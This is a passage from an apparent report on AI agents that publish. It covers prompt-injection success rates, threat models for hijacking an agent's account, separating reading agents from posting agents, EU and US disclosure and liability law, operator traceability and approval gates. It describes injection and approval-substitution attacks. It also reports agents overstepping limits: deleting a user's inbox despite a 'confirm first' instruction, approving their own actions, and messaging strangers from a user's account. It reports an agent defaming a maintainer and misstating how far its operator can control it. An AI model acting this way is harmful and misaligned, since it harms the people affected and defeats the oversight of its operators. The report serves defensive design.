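Models have become much better at resisting injections, but the measured rates of successful attacks vary widely between tests. Dziemian and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, a public competition organised by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final answer.

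The participants could read the conversation that came before the planted text and knew exactly which action they wanted from the agent, advantages that real attackers often lack. Most of the models also ran without their usual step-by-step reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. A real attacker may have several turns, as the researcher with the constitution did.

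Newer figures come mostly from the developers. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, on a browser test and a more general Gray Swan test. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol. The table lists these beside older results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat's coverage of Claude Opus 4.6.

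| Model | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
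| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The clearest sign of progress is the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because both figures come from the same test. Comparisons between different tests are much less reliable. Opus 4.5 did about nine times worse against a single very strong attack than against the average attempt in the competition. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one environment and failed often in another, so an operator should look for a test that resembles the agent's work.

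For an agent that publishes, the most relevant figure is usually its resistance to indirect injection, in which the attack arrives through a web page, an email or a tool. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for an earlier OpenAI model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better in every injection test. It also reports that the new model is in some cases more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions.

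Even if only 2.87% of attacks succeed, an agent that reads widely may still obey one. If it reads 1,000 pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, it will encounter about 37 attacks a year, and roughly one will succeed. An operator might accept this risk for a small blog. But an attacker who doesn't need to control a particular agent can plant the same text where 10,000 such agents will read it and expect about 287 of them to obey.

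This calculation assumes ordinary attacks and independent results, but an attacker can reword a failed attack and try again. In the competition, successful attacks kept rising in step with attempts. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. People fall for hoaxes too, but the same hoax doesn't usually fool hundreds of editors on the same day.

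Willison writes that stopping 95% of attacks, as some companies promise to do, is "very much a failing grade" in web security. The newest models stop more than 95% in many tests, but his reasoning still holds against a determined attacker. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of language models, because instructions and data reach the model in the same form. If they are right, the share of attacks that succeed may keep falling without reaching zero, so operators should limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds.

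### An account worth taking over

An agent's own account becomes a more attractive target as it gains followers. Readers who have found its past posts accurate are more likely to believe the next one, and an attacker who takes control of the agent can exploit that trust immediately. An old account may also be able to post on sites that reject posts from new accounts, such as the forum that deleted Tenner's post. Money is an obvious motive, since an attacker who controlled MJ Rathbun, for example, could have used its blog to advertise the cryptocurrency named after it to everyone following the dispute.

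An attacker can use prompt injection to publish one post from an agent's account without knowing its password. A full takeover lasts longer and, according to IMDA, gives the attacker every login the agent uses. By default, OpenClaw can read any file that the person who installed it can read, including its own stored login details. According to IMDA's guidance, more than 400 security flaws had been reported in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical, though its developers have fixed many of them. Security researchers had also found 824 malicious "skills" by February. Skills are files that operators download to teach an agent new tasks, so an operator can install an attacker's instructions along with a useful feature.

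The website cannot easily detect the problem. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid login does not show which actions someone has authorised. When a person's account suddenly advertises a cryptocurrency, friends may notice and call the person. An agent's followers may assume that its operator changed the instructions, and if they don't know who the operator is, they cannot contact the operator to check.

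Other agents may also follow the account. If they read its posts as part of their work, the attacker can reach all of them by planting instructions in a post. The fake system update in *Agents of Chaos* was meant to spread this way, but it failed because the first agent refused to post it.

### Separating reading from posting

The simplest restriction is a fixed list of destinations. The harness could let an agent post to one blog and email only people who have written to it first. Under that rule, Ash could not have sent the accusation to everyone it knew, whatever the false Chris told it. IMDA recommends sending all outgoing traffic through a separate program that checks the destination and limits how much the agent sends. The agent must not be able to change that program, or an attacker could tell the agent to remove the limits. A fixed list doesn't control what the agent says on its own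 blog, however. The operator should also restrict links and images in posts, since they can carry data to destinations that aren't on the list.

An operator can go further and have one agent that cannot publish read letters and web pages, while a second agent publishes without ever seeing a stranger's words. This follows IMDA's advice to use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that does everything, but it only works if the first agent cannot pass an attacker's text to the second. A free-form summary might contain the planted instruction, just as Ash passed on the link to its constitution.

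The reading agent should therefore fill in a form with fixed choices. For example, it could sort readers' letters into ten topics and report that twelve people had asked about installation. The posting agent would receive only the topic and the number, then write a guide from the software's documentation. An attacker could send a dozen letters to influence the next topic, but could not choose a sentence in the post or add someone's name to it.

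The posting agent should also have no access to private data. It doesn't need the operator's email, files or contacts to write an installation guide. It doesn't need the blog's password either, because a separate program can add the login details when the agent submits a post, as IMDA suggests. The account's recovery address should be a mailbox that neither agent can read. Otherwise, an attacker could request a new password and get the reading agent to reveal the reset link.

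These restrictions keep the agent from reading untrusted text, so it cannot quote a reader's letter, answer a criticism or report on the day's news. An operator who wants such posts has to let the posting agent read untrusted text, and should then have a person approve each post that draws on it. Posts based only on the operator's own material still don't need approval if the agent writes them in a fresh session, without notes from the untrusted text.

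## Whose name is on the post, and who answers for it

Most of these precautions are up to the operator, and an operator nobody can identify has less reason to take them. When an agent publishes under its own name, readers learn that a machine wrote the text, but they may not learn who set the agent up, who profits from it or who can switch it off.

### What an agent's name tells a reader

The name MJ Rathbun alluded to a dead scientist and to the agent's software, but readers could not tell from it who the operator was. According to a comment on The Shamblog, one reader searched for the account's profile picture and found Mary J. Rathbun, an American zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943. Another reader replied that it would be stranger if an OpenClaw agent's name had no crab or lobster reference.

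The agent's own account of who ran it was no more reliable. In one comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that "MJ" had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but it also gave MJ as the name of its own account. Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on. The agent that Wikipedia blocked volunteered what it said was its operator's full name, but even a clear answer can be wrong, and a mistake could send angry readers to an innocent person.

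The AI Village signed its Christmas emails with a model's name, which led some people to blame Anthropic. The emails also linked to the Village, but the complaint about the signature is still fair, because most people look at the signature first, and it named a well-known product instead of the organisation that chose to send the email. Many unrelated agents also run on the same model, and an operator can change models without changing anything else, as MJ Rathbun's did. With a signature such as "an AI agent run by Sage, using Claude Opus 4.5", Rob Pike would have known whom to complain to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later introduced itself on the EA Forum in roughly this way.

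### A message from the user's account

An agent that writes in its user's name has the opposite problem. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse sell his keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse accepted an offer, arranged a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb knew nothing about the visit.

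The buyer at least knew whose account had sent the messages, which is more than Shambaugh knew about his attacker. Robb and the buyer made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. But because the messages came under Robb's name, the buyer thought Robb was writing them. Someone who reads "I'm here" from a seller's account will assume the seller is at home. If the messages had come from "Muse, Matt Robb's AI agent", the buyer would have had a reason to check with Robb before travelling to his house.

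With a label, the buyer would have known how far to trust the arrangement, but the label would not have stopped Muse from giving out the address. That depended on what information Muse had and was allowed to share. The most useful signature in this case named both the agent and the user.

A person's name is also becoming a weaker sign that the person chose the words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to improve people's posts on contested topics while preserving the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

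### Labels and authorship on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, in effect labels every post as the work of an AI, because people are not supposed to post there. The label proved unreliable soon after the site opened on 28 January 2026. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. 404 Media found that anyone could use the same weakness to post as any agent.

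Li, of Tsinghua University, also tried to measure how much people influenced the agents. This study appears to be the source of the estimate, cited by Shambaugh, that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The study's figure is 54.8%, but it is a share of accounts, not activity, and it is not a count of people posing as bots.

Li's method relies on the timers that wake OpenClaw agents. On Moltbook these usually went off every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured how uneven the intervals were with the coefficient of variation:

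coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose an agent posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) is about 0.18. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4, but the coefficient rises to 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while 29.9% fell in between.

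A high coefficient is supposed to indicate that someone prompted the agent between its scheduled sessions. The model may still have written every word, which is very different from a person typing the post and pretending to be a bot.

It is also unclear how well the method detects prompting. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to mean that accounts with people behind them returned first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of accounts with regular timing, 47.9%, in the first few days after the restart, and attributes it to automated agents returning before people did. These explanations contradict each other. Irregular timing was also unrelated to promotional language in the posts and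 to the characteristics of the owners' accounts.

Software can act at irregular intervals without human involvement. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of Moltbook's most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them. One acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. That study counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li excluded comments because agents write them in reaction to others. Even so, the 54.8% is best read as the share of frequent posters that did not post on a steady schedule, whatever the reason.

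Moltbook also had a test for whether an account was an AI, but it made mistakes in both directions. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent called eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly a fifth of them less than a second after the one before. The account was almost certainly automated, yet the site briefly suspended it for failing the test before reinstating it as verified. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people also got around the verification to run large spam and prompt injection campaigns.

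Even a perfect test would not show whose idea a post was. *When Agents Talk* points out that people write the agents' instruction files, so an agent that publishes a harmful post may be doing what its operator wanted. Account names can also make one operator look like several. Li found that four accounts had written about a third of all comments, almost all of them on one day. When they commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Readers saw four agents and would probably have judged the comments differently if each had carried the same operator's name.

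### What platforms require

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 popular social media platforms. Just over two thirds dealt explicitly with AI-generated content, and the rest relied on their general rules. The platforms mostly applied their existing rules to AI content and asked for labels or added them. Fewer restricted AI content as such or limited how much money users could earn from it. The researchers collected the policies between April and June 2025, well before MJ Rathbun started its blog. They studied how platforms govern content and did not cover accounts that run without a person.

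A rule on AI content depends on how someone made a post, while a rule on automated accounts depends on who or what controls the account. A platform can have one without the other. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) lists X, Reddit and Bluesky among the major platforms that do not require users to disclose AI content. But all three have restricted bots in some way.

X's developer policy has required anyone who runs a bot through its programming interface to state what the account is and who is responsible for it. Its automation rules have also banned scripts that operate the website, which is how an agent with a browser would post. Bluesky has let bots label their own accounts, and in its guidance it asks developers to have bots interact only with people who have tagged them. Following that guidance would have ruled out the Village's Christmas notes but not its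 replies to Schiavo. On Reddit, individual communities have made many of the rules on AI text, and the site itself suspended the Village's agent o1 for being a bot.

GitHub's terms of service have long allowed "machine accounts". A person, not a program, has to register the account, accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. Under these terms, a person was responsible for MJ Rathbun from the start, but Shambaugh could not see who that person was.

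Platforms also have trouble enforcing labels, because an honest operator can lose readers by using one. Suppose an account loses 20% of its readers if it uses a label and half if it is caught without one. If the platform catches one unlabelled account in four, going unlabelled loses an account 12.5% of its readers on average, so an operator who cares only about readers will leave the label off. If the platform catches two in three, the average loss rises to about 33%, and the label is the better choice. Wu and colleagues note that even the best software for detecting AI content is often less than 80% accurate.

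In their full model, which also includes production costs, quality and penalties, mandatory disclosure is best for a platform only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the platform does best to relax enforcement and eventually give it up, because labels then drive viewers away from good content. The model covers creators who earn money from viewers, but leaves out the harm a post can do to the person it describes, which is the main reason to label agents like MJ Rathbun. If platforms follow their own interests, they may therefore drop such labels just as agents get better at writing convincing attacks.

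### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union regulates disclosure by law rather than leaving it to the platforms. Article 50 of its AI Act sets several duties to disclose the use of AI. Some apply to the provider, the company that offers an AI system under its own name, and others to the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An agent's operator is usually the deployer but can also be the provider.

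Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further for agents, which should disclose both that they are artificial and "the person on whose behalf" they are acting. The Commission gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The agent must also disclose what it is when asked.

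On this reading, an email from "Leo Ashford" that identifies its sender as an AI agent would meet only half of the requirement, because the recipient would still not know who operated the agent. The emails in which the café agent in Stockholm impersonated two employees would meet neither half. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Act itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so a court could decide that the duty does not include naming the operator.

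The provider also has a duty to make the disclosure work, no matter who operates the system. That is hard with software like OpenClaw, because both the operator and the agent can delete a line about disclosure from the instruction file.

Deployers have a separate duty for published text. Article 50(4), reproduced in the European Union's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, requires them to disclose that an AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public "on matters of public interest". They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility for the publication".

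The European Commission considers a text published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, so private correspondence doesn't count. It interprets public interest to include politics, health and consumer safety, as well as scientific and cultural developments that people might debate. An agent's blog post about a new vaccine would need a label, but its thank-you email to a programmer would not, at least under this paragraph. A list of bug fixes probably wouldn't need one either.

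To qualify for the exemption, a reviewer with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance of the text, which includes checking the facts. Correcting the spelling, giving a quick approval or having another AI review the text is not enough. If an agent changes the substance after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The responsible person or organisation should also publish contact details where readers can easily find them.

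Article 50(4) thus lets the operator choose between labelling a text as AI-generated and having an editor take responsibility for it. Either helps a reader decide how much to trust the text, but an accountable editor is much more useful to someone the text accuses, because an "AI-generated" label doesn't identify anyone they can contact.

The main gap in the duty to label published text is that it does not apply to people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional way. The Commission's examples include people who post their own deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as professional, so a person whose iLands agent brings in a steady income would not be exempt. But MJ Rathbun's operator, who described the project as a social experiment, might well have been.

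Free software gets no general exemption. But the Commission exempts the makers of components that are not themselves AI systems. OpenClaw's developers could argue that they make only a component, since each operator connects a model to it. An organisation that builds an agent from such components and uses it under its own name could then become the provider.

The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the outputs that need no mark. Readers can't see these marks, so they don't replace the visible label. They could, however, help a platform find unlabelled posts.

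Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026, which has now passed, to add the machine-readable marks. The duties also apply to operators outside the EU who foresee that people in the EU will use the output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, but it then has to find the operator.

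China's rules, as written, are broader. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country that requires labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces, whatever its form.

### Who is liable in the United States

Nobody can sue an agent, because it is not a legal person. Anyone it defames can sue only the operator, the developer or the website that carried the post.

The website is usually the hardest to sue. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of content that others provide, so it would normally protect GitHub as the host of an agent's blog. It does not protect anyone who helped create or develop the content, so the agent's operator could not rely on it as easily.

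The operator is the more natural defendant. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts often follow, defines publication as communicating a defamatory statement, intentionally or through a negligent act, to someone other than the person defamed. An operator who gives an agent a blog, tells it to post often and never reads the posts could meet the negligence part of that definition. The Restatement also covers people who know that a defamatory statement is on display on their property and unreasonably fail to remove it. If a court extended this rule to blogs, it might ask why MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days.

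The person suing also has to prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least negligence. A public official or public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. An operator who never read the post can plausibly deny knowing what it said. Operators whose agents write about politicians therefore have a perverse reason not to read the posts, unless courts decide that letting an agent publish unread accusations is itself reckless.

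The best-known AI defamation suits concern chatbots and search results from large companies, so they don't resolve these questions. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims from its chatbot, reached a settlement in August 2025, and then sued Google. The solar company Wolf River Electric also sued Google, over an AI-written search summary that wrongly reported a lawsuit against the company.

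In these cases the same company made the AI and ran the service. With an agent like MJ Rathbun, the developer may have known nothing about the blog. The reasoning in *Walters* would also help an operator less, since a public post may carry no warning and can reach thousands of people who do believe it.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. They can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether others share the blame. The operator of a blogging agent could still argue that nobody would have expected a bug-fixing program to attack a maintainer, although the attack on Shambaugh has weakened that argument.

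MJ Rathbun made a version of the argument that AB 316 excludes. In a comment reproduced on The Shamblog, it wrote that a boss can warn or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because an operator can take away the agent's blog, require approval for its posts or switch it off, which is far more control than an employer has over an employee.

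The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 covers emails whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service, whoever or whatever wrote them. Senders don't need permission to write, but they must use accurate sender details and an honest subject line, identify the message as an advertisement, include a valid postal address, offer a way to opt out, and honour opt-outs within ten business days. Emails that offer research for $25 would most likely fall under the Act, while thank-you notes from the AI Village would not, because they sold nothing. The postal address requirement has provided a modest form of traceability for over twenty years, but many spammers ignore it.

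### Traceable operators

All of these laws work better if someone can find the operator. Shambaugh argues on The Shamblog that untraceable agents break public debate, which depends on people knowing whom to criticise or ignore. He proposes requiring AI agents to be identified and traceable to their owners, making operators liable for them, and obliging platforms to enforce these rules.

The proposal combines several steps that could be taken separately. Identification means labeling an account as an agent's, and Moltbook shows how unreliable that can be. Liability determines who pays. Traceability links the account to whoever is liable, and it matters most in a case like Shambaugh's, where everyone could see that the author claimed to be an agent but no one could reach its operator.

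One objection to making operators identify themselves is that anonymity protects people with good reasons to hide. A worker might use an agent to publish evidence of an employer's misconduct, or a dissident might run one that reports on a government. If they have to register, a leak or an official request could expose them. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* in 1995, so a US law requiring every operator to sign publicly could face a constitutional challenge.

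This is a good argument against making every operator's name public, but a weaker one for allowing agents that nobody can trace. The worker can still publish anonymously by hand, even if an agent drafts the text. Registration would only prevent the worker from having a machine publish around the clock with nobody answerable for it. The dissident has the stronger case, because an authoritarian government could use the register to find its critics, and a platform operating there may be unable to refuse it access.

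Another objection is that rules won't reach people who run open models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Shambaugh concedes that the major AI companies' safeguards don't help there. A register of models or of copies of OpenClaw would fail because people can install a program at home without telling anyone. But to find readers, an agent usually needs an account on somebody else's service. GitHub can ask who is responsible for an account regardless of which model writes the posts.

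An operator can still pass the agent off as a person, which is probably the easiest way around a registration rule. An operator can also avoid the large platforms, as the agent Tenner did by its own account when it set up a mail server on a rented computer. The company that rents out the computer may still have the operator's payment details. A determined attacker can get past all of these checks with a stolen card or a false name. MJ Rathbun's operator, who published the agent's instruction file and later shut the agent down on request, does not seem like someone who would have done that. Registration would mostly catch careless operators, who so far seem to account for much of the trouble.

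### A public name or a confidential one

A platform could show the operator's name beside each post or keep it on file. Readers can use a public name immediately. If the name had been public, Shambaugh could have written to the operator on the evening of the attack, and an operator with a reputation at stake might have read the agent's posts more carefully.

Naming the operator also exposes them to public retaliation. After the attack on Shambaugh, people filled MJ Rathbun's pages with text meant to disable or hijack it, and one commenter on The Shamblog wrote that the humans in the affair scared them most. If the operator's name and employer had been public, some of these people might have gone after the operator too. An operator whose agent had made a clumsy mistake could suffer more than the person the agent wrote about.

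If the platform keeps the operator's name confidential, readers see only that the agent has a verified operator. Anyone with a complaint sends it to the platform, which passes it on to the operator and can suspend the agent if nobody replies. The platform can also tell when the same operator runs several accounts or returns with a new agent after a ban. If the dispute goes to court, a judge can order the platform to reveal the name. Many American courts already require some evidence for a claim before they let someone unmask an anonymous poster, so they would not need a new procedure for agents.

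This protects harmless operators better, but it is slower. Shambaugh had to respond within hours, and a court order can take months. It also depends on the platform to answer complaints and keep the names safe. Moltbook had a database linking its agents to human accounts, and left it open to the public.

A contact address that reaches a person would solve much of the problem without a public name. Similarly, the European Commission lets publishers of text identify the responsible role, such as the editor, instead of naming an individual. A confidential name and a monitored address seem enough for a hobbyist's agent that writes about its own code. The case for a public name is stronger when an agent sells things, writes to strangers or makes claims about named people, because the operator has chosen to involve people who never agreed to deal with an anonymous business or accuser.

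Either kind of name is useful only if somebody has verified it. Otherwise an operator can enter a stranger's name, and the stranger will get the complaints. The Commission suggests that the EU's planned digital identity wallets could hold electronic certificates showing who an agent acts for and what it may do. Checking that someone controls an agent is much simpler. When Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward, he told them to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Doing both would prove that they controlled the agent without revealing their name.

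## How approval gates work and where they fail

An approval gate holds an agent's action until a person or another program allows or refuses it. When the action is a post or an email, the operator can stop it before anyone outside sees it.

### From draft to release

Suppose an agent that maintains a piece of software tries to email someone who reported a bug. The model outputs a request to send the email, just as it would without a gate, but the harness pauses the request and checks it against a set of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual order. Deny rules come first, and no other rule can override them. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and anything that matches neither kind of rule goes to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. An operator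 might deny any post that contains a password, allow corrections to the agent's own installation guide, and review everything else, including this email.

The reviewer needs to see the full text, every recipient and the sending account, not just the agent's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks in which a reviewer sees only a harmless-looking summary. The agent's opinion of its own draft can also sway the reviewer, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. It also advises naming the person responsible for the decision. If drafts go to a shared inbox, everyone may assume somebody else has read them.

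If the reviewer approves the draft, the harness sends that version. If the reviewer refuses, the harness returns the refusal to the model, preferably with a reason, and the agent can submit a new draft.

### Why an approval covers one text and one destination

Approval does little good if the agent can change the message afterwards. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes this weakness in web browsers. A malicious page shows a harmless recipient while the person decides, then substitutes another just after they click "Approve". The proposed defence records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the request about to leave the browser, and cancels the action if they differ. An agent can cause the same problem without an attacker, for example by polishing the text or adding a second address after approval.

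The harness can prevent this by keeping a copy of the approved draft and sending that copy. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes two further conditions. Each approval works only once, so permission to send one thank-you note doesn't cover fifty. It also lapses if the target, the content or the surrounding situation changes. For example, if someone fixes the bug while the email is waiting, a sentence saying the bug is still there becomes false even though nobody has edited it.

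Approval also has to cover the text and the destination together. *PerMIT* (2026), a security design for agents with long-term memory, requires a user to have typed or accepted the exact value of each sensitive input to a tool. But it authorises each value separately, so an agent could send a paragraph the user accepted for one email to an address they accepted for another, without the user agreeing to that combination.

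Links remain a problem even when the harness sends exactly the approved text, because the linked page can change completely after approval. The agent Ash saved a link to a "constitution" that a researcher later rewrote, and an approved post could contain the same kind of link. A reviewer should therefore be wary of links to documents that outsiders can edit.

### A gate and a request to ask first

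An operator could write "ask me before you post" in the instruction file. This takes almost no effort and often works, but the model still decides whether to ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

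*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a smaller failure of the same kind. A user told an agent not to copy his wife on emails to vendors, and the agent promised not to. Two emails later, it wrote to a tile studio to book an installation and copied his wife. A rule in the harness that blocked her address on those emails would have prevented this even if the model forgot the instruction. The agents in this study also showed good judgement without a gate. In all three runs of another task, OpenClaw declined to write to a moving company because the request had come from inside an email.

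A gate in the harness works only for actions that pass through it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and could open Gmail without approval. Similarly, an agent that has its blog's password can publish from the command line without reaching the gate. The harness therefore has to keep the password where the agent can't access it, and the agent must not be able to edit the rules.

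Michael and Roesner also found that the setting name "Needs approval" can mislead users, because Claude sometimes approved its own actions under that setting. In one case it created an email draft without asking, and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. An unsent draft does little harm, but the user could stop this behaviour only by blocking the tool.

### The AI Village's outreach gate

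Agents in the AI Village use a tool called "request outreach approval" to ask for permission to contact people. The agent enters the recipient and the content, and the organisers approve or refuse the request. According to Binksmith, they approve it only if they expect the message to provide "substantial value to the human recipient".

This test doesn't count a message's usefulness to the agent. A thank-you note may bring an agent closer to its target for acts of kindness, but it fails unless it substantially benefits the recipient. The organisers added the gate because agents often overestimated the benefit to recipients or didn't consider it at all.

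The organisers otherwise avoid interfering, because they want to see what the agents do on their own. After announcing a goal, they typically send one to four messages a week to steer the agents. They evidently thought outreach was different enough to justify giving up some of that independence.

Binksmith describes the exemption for replies as covering people who reached out to the agents, so it would not cover the follow-up emails to charities the agents had contacted first.

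The agents may also contact AIs outside the Village without approval. A false claim could reach people this way, because the AI that receives it may forward it to its operator or repeat it in public. The exemption seems reasonable if no person sees the message.

The gate relies mostly on the agent following an instruction. If the organisers refuse a request, the agent gets a prompt telling it not to send the message. Binksmith mentions no technical block, and the agents still have Gmail and a browser. This is less risky in the Village than elsewhere because the agents run for four hours a day in public view. An operator whose agent works overnight would need a gate that the agent can't bypass.

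### What people approve

Even a perfectly enforced gate depends on the reviewer. Yan tested this by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel, purchases and personal data. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

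Yan divided the participants into three groups. The first decided on every action. In the second, an AI model had let eight harmless actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. The third group began by setting rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

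| How the group decided | People | Unwanted actions that went through | How many of those a person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action separately | 34 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 |
| After screening by a model | 44 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 |
| By rules written in advance | 35 | 148 of 245 (60%) | 133 |

People approved 371 of the 386 unwanted actions that went through. The remaining 15 ran automatically because a participant had chosen "allow".

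The third group did worst, but after correction for multiple comparisons, only its difference from the first group remained statistically reliable. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan could not establish why they approved more than the others. Some had changed their minds. In 24 of the 56 cases where participants were asked about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved it.

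"Unwanted" means outside the assigned task, and participants may have thought some of these actions useful. Nearly all approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 43% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. They were most suspicious of the public post, but 7 of 34 people in the first group allowed it, as did 13 of 44 in the second and 15 of the 31 people in the third group whose rules left the decision to them. Nothing real was at stake, so people might be more careful with their own accounts, but they also had only one short session in which to get tired.

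Approval gates seem to fail more often as a session gets longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a programming agent. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, but neither fact easily explains the fall within a session.

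Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need more changes. An operator could review an agent's publishing plans as a weekly list of proposed topics and recipients, which is short enough to think about. But approving the list would not approve the posts themselves.

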